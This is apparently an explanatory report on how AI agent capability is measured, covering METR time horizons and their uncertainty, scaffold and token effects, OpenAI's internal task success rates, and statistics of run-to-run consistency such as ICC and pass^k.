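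### Too few long tasks

A horizon estimate is most precise when the suite has plenty of tasks that the model can do and plenty that it can't. Fewer and fewer tasks are beyond recent models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

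The interval stretches much further up than down because a model that passes most of the longest tasks provides little data on where it would start to fail. The fit then extends the curve past the data, where small changes in the slope move the 50% point a long way. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

Human times are also weakest for the longest tasks, because METR estimated nearly all of those times rather than measuring them. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28 to 47% when people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, were counted. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible bias. If stronger people attempted the harder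 tasks, those tasks look shorter than they should, which could also change the doubling time.

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, points out that the longest horizons of 2025 were between one and four hours, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks of that length. One or two extra successes could therefore change a model's horizon noticeably. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons.

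The post also argues that a company could raise its models' horizons, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems, since the task descriptions are public and many of the tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning. It adds that the exponential trend might be an artefact of the curve. With the slope fixed at 0.7, the post found much the same trend using each model's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks the model had solved.

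METR staff replied in the comments, where one of them replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude one and still got exponential growth. On this account, the trend arises because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' scores on them have been rising at a roughly steady rate, so each equal gain in score multiplies the horizon by a similar factor. Another commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The nine-point gain from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a horizon about three times as long.

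That reply disposes of the worry about the curve, I would say, only to sharpen a different one.

Scores of 75% and 66% can translate into a threefold difference in horizon. The difference looks so large because the horizon measures difficulty in human time. METR has good evidence that human time tracks difficulty for its agents, but a model with triple the horizon may not seem three times as capable to the people using it.

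METR largely agreed about the number of tasks. The METR note acknowledges that the small suite was fine at first but was becoming a problem, and that it was unclear whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The note still defends the slope of the long-run trend. Horizons in the original study span a factor of about 3,000, so a factor-of-two error in one model's horizon barely changes the slope.

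This argument defends the trend since 2019 well, but it is weaker for the pace in 2025 alone, which depended much more on the 14 tasks. The note includes a colleague's concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration. The criticism about training also still applies. As acknowledged in the note, developers can train models on anything a computer can grade, and it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate the ability of models trained that way.

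Building more long tasks would help, but it takes a lot of work. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher estimated that collecting the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years. The reply also said that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. Cotra suspects that the concept of task length starts to break down for tasks that would take a person several weeks of full-time work. A month-long software project can usually be split into pieces that several people work on at once, whereas debugging one failing test is hard to divide. If Cotra is right, there may be few truly month-long tasks to put in a benchmark, and an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on much larger projects by dividing the work with other agents. Cotra doubts that this would fully work,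 because the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks and found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. On software tasks with exact specifications, horizons may already have been above 100 hours in early 2026, when the horizon on METR's suite was 12 hours. Cotra points to agents that completed such tasks by writing a C compiler and porting a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

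### Model size and reasoning

Comparing models of different sizes from one family shows the effect of scale more clearly than comparing models by release date. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion on their running-total task, with one addition per turn. They told the models to answer without reasoning first.

The task supplies every fact and spells out the plan, so a larger model has no advantage in knowledge or planning. The larger models still kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains did not appear to shrink as size grew, although the researchers chose not to fit a formula because each family had at most four sizes.

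A model that is only slightly more accurate on each step can do much better on a long task. Under the s^n model, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task an agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. On a single-step test, the same improvement raises the score by only half a percentage point. Scores on short questions can therefore flatten out while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

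It is unclear why larger models are more reliable at such simple sums. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. They tried to imitate this effect by combining several answers from the same model, but that did not reproduce the gains from size.

When the conversation history was free of errors, larger models did better at turn 100, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But when the researchers planted mistakes in the history, even those models became less accurate, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, it tends to follow a string of wrong answers with another. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so scale may even make the problem worse.

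The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations but do not distinguish between their effects. Training on rewards may lead a model to favor the right answer over a likely continuation, or the model may start fresh each turn because its earlier reasoning is no longer in its context.

Reasoning made an even bigger difference when the researchers put many additions into a single turn and measured how many a model could do with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, nor Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could do more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, is the same size and managed more than 100. That gain is far larger than any that size alone produced in these experiments.

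The frontier reasoning models of 2025 were further apart than their METR results would suggest.

| Model | Additions in one turn | METR 50% horizon, original suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 138 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 75 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 109 minutes |

GPT-5 did five times as many additions as Claude Sonnet 4, but its time horizon was less than twice as long, and Grok 4 and Sonnet 4 rank in opposite order in the two columns. An agent with command-line access would write a short script to do the sum. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent must also choose its actions and can correct its mistakes.

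Comparisons between models of different sizes in the same family are harder to find for agents on realistic tasks, because the leading companies rarely publish model sizes. Anthropic's two main lines, Sonnet and the more expensive Opus, offer a rough substitute. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4 had a time horizon of 86 minutes and Sonnet 4 had one of 75 minutes, a difference too small to be meaningful given the confidence intervals. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes and Sonnet 4.5 reached 122, but Opus 4.5 came out later and the intervals still overlap.

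The change from one generation to the next was larger. On the enlarged suite, the Opus line went from 101 minutes to 320 minutes and then to about 12 hours in less than a year. The last step is slightly uncertain, because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, after publishing the first two figures. Even so, the correction and noise in the tasks are unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise.

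Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Poor planning and faulty reasoning accounted for 10 of GPT-4's failures and 13 of o1's, while giving up too early accounted for 8 and 16. Because o1 had already solved the easier tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so the higher counts do not mean that it was worse in these areas. The researchers saw the clearest improvements between model generations in using tools, in reasoning and writing code, and in adapting after a mistake.

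### Token budgets and scaffolds

Every run has a token limit, and an agent that reaches it fails even if the work was going well. This affects long tasks most. In the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, agents used about 14,000 tokens per tool call. At that rate, a limit of 2 million tokens would end every run at around the 145th call. Agents would fail every task that needs 200 calls, and a curve fitted to the results would show a shorter horizon, even though the model's ability had not changed.

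METR checks whether each model had enough tokens before publishing its horizon, but does not report how much a larger or smaller budget would change the result. The additions experiment shows that extra tokens can make a very large difference when a model uses them for reasoning. Sampling many answers in parallel and taking a majority vote brought only marginal gains on the same task.

The scaffold's effect varies more than one might expect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. One of the defaults, ReAct, is little more than the basic loop of acting, reading the result and acting again. Another, Triframe, gets advice from a language model before each action. Neither product appeared to produce longer time horizons than the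 defaults, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR's move to new evaluation software in January 2026 provided a second test. METR ran five models on the original tasks under both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old one. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes under the old system and 78 under the new one. On the enlarged task suite, the two horizons were nearly equal, at 116 and 119 minutes. These differences are small compared with the width of the confidence intervals.

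They are small partly because METR picks a scaffold that suits the model and fixes obvious problems before the measured runs. A poorly matched scaffold can make a much larger difference. Devstral-2's success rate was 63.5% under one scaffold and 34.9% under the other, a gap that corresponds to a fourfold difference in time horizon on a logistic curve with β = 0.8. If the software issues in that comparison behave like METR's tasks, changing the scaffold made as much difference to Devstral-2 as seven or eight months of progress at the pace of the November update.

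## Do benchmark success rates hold for real work?

Agents finish less of the work people give them than benchmark results predict. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks delegated by its staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November estimates, which count only tasks agents finished without human intervention.

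| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The best public models in Kinniment and colleagues' update have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a typical logistic slope of 0.8 would succeed on 85% of three-hour tasks and 77% of six-hour tasks. These rates are about twice what OpenAI found.

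### How OpenAI estimated success and length

The task lengths in OpenAI's figures are estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the same subject, OpenAI judged success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts tasks by outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the details may have changed.

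OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the September analysis. This probably raised the success rate, because tasks with clear outcomes, such as repairing a script that crashes, tend to be better defined.

Counting only unaided successes, by contrast, understates how often agents can finish alone. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Not counting these as successes would cut the success rate by more than half, but some of the agents would have finished without help, and a researcher who steps in early to save time can't tell which.

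Success rates also differed by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model for its users. The two types of work may differ in typical length, which could explain some of the gap.

With rates this far apart, a change in what people delegate can move the average even if the agent stays the same. An agent with these two success rates would average 30% if a tenth of its tasks were monitoring, and 52% if half were. In its September report, OpenAI says that monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August, which would raise the average, but also that researchers were handing over more high-level work, which would lower it. OpenAI warned that its figures do not isolate changes in capability,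 so the rise from 23% to 46% does not show that the models became twice as capable.

Researchers find the agents useful despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, and people OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

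### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these internal figures to criticize forecasts based on time horizons. He compares horizons at 80% success. His benchmark figures are the METR horizons that models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would imply, not direct METR measurements.

| Benchmark estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
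|---|---|---|
| For matching models | 33 | 41 |
| For the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam took the Google data from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components are becoming automated.

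OpenAI's two length bands provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The table below gives the results of fitting a logistic curve to them, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure. Both 80% horizons are extrapolations, since they fall far below two hours, where the data begin, but they suggest that his estimate is reasonable.

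The same calculation also weakens Naam's claim that the gap is widening, which he bases on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In the fitted curves, the 80% horizon barely changed from March to October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed because the curve became flatter, which can also happen with METR's figures. The gap is also smaller at 50% success, where 27 hours is about 12 times 2.2 hours.

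One of the three criticisms Naam lists of his comparison is that the Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. The comparison can also be made without the index, using METR's figures. Since 80% horizons have usually been a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours should have an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The choice of index therefore greatly affects the ratio of 133 but barely affects the ratio of 33.

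Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the other companies, so the best benchmark results come from models that OpenAI and Google don't have. This could explain why Naam's ratios are about four times larger for the frontier than for matching models, but not the 33-fold gap that remains when the models match.

Anthropic's agents may well do better inside Anthropic, but its published measure doesn't settle the question because it can't be converted into a success rate by task length. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

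The third criticism, that the sample contains impossible tasks, is the most serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find an effect that isn't there. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot succeed on more than 80% of them, so its 80% horizon barely measures its ability. The next table shows the October fit repeated after removing different shares of impossible tasks from both bands.

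| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

Removing 20% of tasks as impossible lengthens the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.7, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. Removing 30% would shrink it to about 7-fold. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown. They could account for a good part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to account for all of it.

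### Context, messiness and domain

Some of the remaining gap may arise because METR's and OpenAI's time estimates describe different kinds of people. METR's task lengths reflect competent newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a task it lists at 12 minutes might take one of METR's newcomers between one hour and three and a half. That would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold, though the exact factor is very uncertain because the comparison was small. Still, a difference of this kind could matter as much as anything on Naam's list, and it would mean that part of the gap comes from how task length is measured rather than from weak agents.

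Missing context also makes the work harder. METR's benchmark tasks are isolated and require no prior knowledge of a codebase, according to its note on the limits of time horizons. A researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or on knowing which dataset the team no longer trusts, so an agent without that context can fail even if it follows the instructions exactly.

To measure how much this sort of difference matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as an unfamiliar situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, but the researchers thought writing a good research paper would have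 at least nine.

If each added messiness feature lowers the success rate by 8 points, going from three features to nine would lower it from 85% to 37%, not far from OpenAI's 46%. Nobody has shown that the effect stays linear beyond the tasks tested, so the match may be luck, but messiness could plausibly produce a gap of this size. Success rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it.

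The kind of work matters even more. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Competition mathematics, science questions and programming all had 50% horizons of roughly one to three hours, 40 to 100 times longer than the horizons for using a computer by sight.

Inaccurate mouse clicks explain some of that difference. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them. But horizons were also about 50 times shorter on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicks can't explain all of the difference. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for programming, but were about two years behind. Horizons for self-driving were growing much more slowly, doubling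 about every 20 months.

On some work, the time a task takes a person may not predict an AI agent's success at all. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and a researcher on METR's original study later said they still did not know why it failed to predict success.

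METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, partly because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. In 2025, METR did not know how big the gap was, or whether real-world horizons were only shorter or also growing more slowly. OpenAI's figures are some of the first evidence on this, although changes in delegation make the growth rate hard to interpret.

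### When people grade the work

Automated tests check whether code behaves correctly in the cases their writers anticipated, but they rarely check whether the documentation makes sense or whether a colleague could maintain the code. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it was ready to merge. Typical problems were inadequate test coverage, poor documentation and untidy code.

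Bringing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing work up to the maintainers' standard would have taken an estimated 20 to 30 minutes per task, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. The work was therefore useful even though it fell short of that standard. Newer models may leave less to fix.

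## When an agent succeeds half the time, is it on the same tasks each time?

An agent that succeeds half the time mostly succeeds on the same tasks each time. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range around the model's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

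The thirds are approximate. The horizon matches METR's original suite, which has 14 tasks of one to four hours, so each third probably contains no more than five tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time, so the agent may still occasionally fail some of the "always" tasks.

### Splitting the variance

Here, a *specialist* is an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and never the others, and a *coin-flipper* is one with an even chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but on a second run the specialist solves the same tasks, while the coin-flipper solves only about half of the tasks it solved the first time.

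Write p_i for an agent's probability of success on task i, and p̄ for the average of these probabilities, which is pass@1. Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of these scores is p̄(1 − p̄), and it splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

Var(p_i) is the between-task variance, and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the within-task variance, averaged over the tasks. A task adds nothing to the within-task variance if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and adds the most if the agent has an even chance of success.

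The formula follows from writing out both parts. The within-task variance is p̄ − E[p_i²], the between-task variance is E[p_i²] − p̄², and adding them cancels E[p_i²]. That term has a simple meaning too. The probability that two independent runs at task i both succeed is p_i², so its average over tasks is pass^2. Therefore:

within-task variance = pass@1 − pass^2

between-task variance = pass^2 − (pass@1)²

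Two runs per task are enough to estimate both the within-task and the between-task variance. The four-task example near the start had a pass@1 of 0.50 and a pass^2 of 0.41, which gives a variance of 0.09 within tasks and 0.16 between tasks.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the between-task share of the total variance. It is 1 for the specialist, 0 for the coin-flipper and 0.64 in the four-task example. It also equals the correlation between two runs at the same task, so it can be used to predict one run from another. If an agent has just succeeded at a randomly chosen task, its chance of succeeding at that task again is p̄ + ICC × (1 − p̄). If it has just failed, its chance of succeeding on the next run is p̄ × (1 − ICC). With a pass@1 of 50% and an ICC of 0.78, those chances are 89% and 11%.

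The variance of the observed success rates across tasks overestimates the true between-task variance, because some of the spread is due to chance. In Milletarì and Kundu's framework, the excess is the within-task variance divided by the number of runs per task. It hardly matters with ten runs per task, but with only two it can make an agent look much more consistent than it is.

### How large is each part?

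Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Scripts compare the agent's work with expert answers and can give partial credit. The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, which gives an ICC of 0.78. GPT-5's ICC on METR's tasks would also be about 0.78 if its success probabilities on the third of tasks with varied results were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

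Consistent failure raises the ICC just as much as consistent success, so an ICC that high does not mean that the agent's successes are dependable. Sonnet 4.6 never passed 63 of the 87 tasks. It passed the other 24 at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

*MultiVerse* (2026) is a larger test of tool-using agents, with 12 models, five scaffolds, 396 tasks and three runs of each combination. The average success rate was 49.2%. If each run had independently had that chance of success, 12% of combinations would have succeeded in all three runs and 87% in at least one. The actual figures were 32.9% and 65.6%.

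If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, three runs give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p). The variance within a task is p(1 − p), so its average is a third of the share of mixed results. For *MultiVerse* that is 0.109 out of a total variance of 0.250, which gives an ICC of about 0.56. Some of the remaining variance comes from differences between the agents, so the ICC of a typical agent in this test is probably lower.

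Two agents with the same success rate can also differ in consistency. On *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on game logic, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both averaged 34.7% over three attempts. GLM-5.2 solved 22% of the tasks on all three attempts and Kimi-K3 solved 15%, which gives ICCs of 0.61 and 0.47. The percentages are consistent with a set of 72 tasks, which would make the gap five tasks, and that could be luck.

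Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the most precise estimates in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran most of their models 64 times on each question. They used GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. Both sets of questions are much shorter tasks than METR's two-hour ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The within-task column can be calculated from the two columns beside it.

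| | Success rate | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1, GPT-4o | 23% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
| GAIA level 1, GPT-5 | 62% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| GAIA level 2, GPT-4o | 23% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.66 |
| GAIA level 2, GPT-5 | 54% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 7% | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.30 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 44% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |
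| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 64% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 |

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and say that GPT-5's improvement on GAIA level 3 came with a large gain in consistency. I'd be careful about interpreting ICC this way.

GPT-5's within-task variance on those questions was more than twice GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed nearly all of them, so its results could vary little within tasks or between them.

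On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the higher success rate but the lower ICC, and Mustahsan and colleagues suggest that greater capability can bring more variability. GPT-5's within-task variance did rise, but its ICC was lower mainly because the between-task variance halved, since most of the questions were easy for it. An ICC therefore describes an agent on a particular set of tasks, and the researchers sensibly recommend publishing the within-task variance next to it. They also counted any run longer than two minutes as a failure, which may have made slower models look less consistent.

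### "Always" and "never" depend on the number of runs

The share of tasks with mixed results grows with the number of runs. About a third of the *MultiVerse* combinations gave mixed results over three runs. In *Bank-World* (2026), four models each attempted 25 banking tasks eight times, and between 11 and 19 of the tasks gave mixed results, depending on the model. Eight attempts give more chances than three for one result to differ, so the banking tasks are not necessarily more erratic. METR's one-third therefore depends partly on how many runs METR made. The within-task variance does not depend on the number of runs in this way.

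The share of tasks with unstable results can also change when a whole experiment is repeated. Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 five more times on 50 of their 87 tasks, with the same configuration. In the original experiment, 25% of tasks had moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In the new runs, 46% did. By a standard statistical test, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the conditions may have changed. The increase came entirely from tasks that Sonnet 4.6 had failed or partly completed in an earlier reference run. Of the 15 tasks it had passed in that run, five were unstable in both experiments.

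Seven other models varied on 18% to 40% of the same 50 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, five models varied on 27% to 42%.

"Never" is the more important label in practice, because it suggests that further attempts are pointless. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. A task with a one-in-ten chance of success would go unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time, so some of the 83 could have been within reach. But "never" was close to the truth for this agent. A modified version attempted each of the 83 tasks eight more times and solved seven of them at least once, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs.

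### What retries can add

A second attempt raises the chance of at least one success from p_i to p_i + p_i(1 − p_i). Averaged over the tasks, the gain is exactly the within-task variance:

pass@2 − pass@1 = E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

The table compares the specialist and the coin-flipper with an agent that follows METR's thirds and has an even chance on each varied task.

| | ICC | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
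|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Thirds | 0.67 | 50% | 58% | 66% | 42% | 34% |
| Coin-flipper | 0 | 50% | 75% | 97% | 25% | 3% |

A third of the tasks are too hard for the agent in the middle row, so it can never get beyond 67%, however many attempts it makes. Nearly all the benefit of retrying comes from the first few retries.

Real benchmarks contain groups of tasks like that. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analysis tasks with several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every one of the 18 tasks in one category. In another category, of 48 tasks, it solved 31% of the tasks on every attempt and 54% on at least one. Of these two categories, retries would have been useful only in the second.

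### Why pass^k is not pass@1 to the power k

Raising pass@1 to the power k correctly estimates an agent's chance of succeeding in all k runs only if the agent, like the coin-flipper, has the same chance of success on every task. For any other agent the estimate is too low, as it was for GPT-4o on τ-bench.

The error grows quickly with k. In Sediqin and colleagues' 87-task experiment, Sonnet 4.6 passed 19.3% of its individual runs. Raising that rate to the fifth power predicts that the agent would pass all five runs on 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 13.8%. The same shortcut overstates how much retries help. It predicts at least one pass in five runs on 66% of tasks, but the actual share was 28%.

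Averaging each task's own pass^k avoids the error, and the curve then falls at first and levels off. In *Bank-World*, the model listed as Sol had a pass^2 of 44%, a pass^4 of 36% and a pass^8 of 32%. The tasks that still contribute to the average at eight attempts are ones the model almost always solves. If all the tasks were equally hard, a pass^2 of 44% would imply a pass^8 of 4%.

### Are METR's 80% horizons ten times too long?

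Differences between tasks of the same length have also led to a dispute over METR's 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the LessWrong post that distinguished two kinds of 80% horizon, argues that METR's are roughly ten times too long.

The post analyses METR's data with an item response model, which estimates each AI model's ability, each task's difficulty, and how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

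Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent solves every task up to the difficulty of an average one-hour task and none harder. On tasks of average difficulty for their length, its 80% horizon is an hour, which the post calls the "typical" horizon. But nearly one in five 15-minute tasks is more than four times as hard as its length suggests, and the agent fails those. On randomly chosen tasks, its 80% horizon is therefore about 16 minutes, which the post calls the "marginal" horizon. The post argues that people who delegate work need the marginal horizon, and that METR reports something close to the typical one.

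A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal one. When METR fits its logistic curve, the data for one-hour tasks include every run on every one-hour task, hard or easy, so the hard tasks already pull the curve down. METR could not have calculated the typical horizon, because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The post's author conceded that the post had described METR's method wrongly, but still doubted that METR's figure is a true marginal horizon.

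For the newest model in the data, which the METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the post's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and its marginal horizon about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Scatter in difficulty can explain only part of the roughly twentyfold gap between the post's two horizons. If difficulty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the post's factor of 4.7, scatter can make the marginal horizon at most 3.7 times shorter than the typical one. That limit applies to an agent with a perfectly sharp cutoff, as in the example, and a more gradual decline makes the difference smaller. The rest of the twentyfold gap must come from other parts of the post's model, perhaps from letting tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong and weak models.

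Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to use. But his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. He suspected that the post treated errors in estimated task length as differences in difficulty. If the estimated human time for a task is too low, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Barry measured the scatter in difficulty using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The post's author accepted that this could explain the difference.

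A more direct check is to track the average success rate among tasks of similar length, without modelling difficulty. METR (2026) did this for Claude Opus 4.6 with a local regression in its March note on modelling assumptions. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes by that method and 70 minutes from the usual logistic curve. Each local estimate is fairly coarse because it draws on half of the tasks, but the result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error.

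In the note, METR also tested how errors in task length affect the horizons. It added extra random error to the lengths, measured the change, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, though anything from no change to 50% longer was plausible. Some other reasonable curves raised them by up to 100%. METR had not yet fitted a model that separates a task's difficulty for AI from the time it takes humans, but thought that doing so was unlikely to move the results outside their confidence intervals.

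METR's 80% horizons therefore look more likely to be somewhat too short than ten times too long, at least for tasks like those in its suite. The post is still right that tasks of the same length differ enormously. An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour will solve many one-hour tasks every time and a few never, rather than having an 80% chance on each.

The hard minority of tasks matters even more at higher reliability. METR's note on the limits of time horizons estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, because a smaller suite could easily miss the kind of task that defeats the agent. The suite would also need to have faults in far fewer than 1% of its tasks. If 2% were impossible because of a mistake in the task, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

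## How much does a benchmark score change from one run to the next?

An agent that takes the same 500-task benchmark twice usually gets scores a point or two apart, and occasionally four or five. The most detailed evidence comes from the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent tries to fix a real issue in a software project and automated tests check the fix. They tested Qwen3-32B, Devstral-2, and DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. They ran each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. In each of the twelve setups, the agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times.

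The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between sweeps, both in percentage points.

| | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
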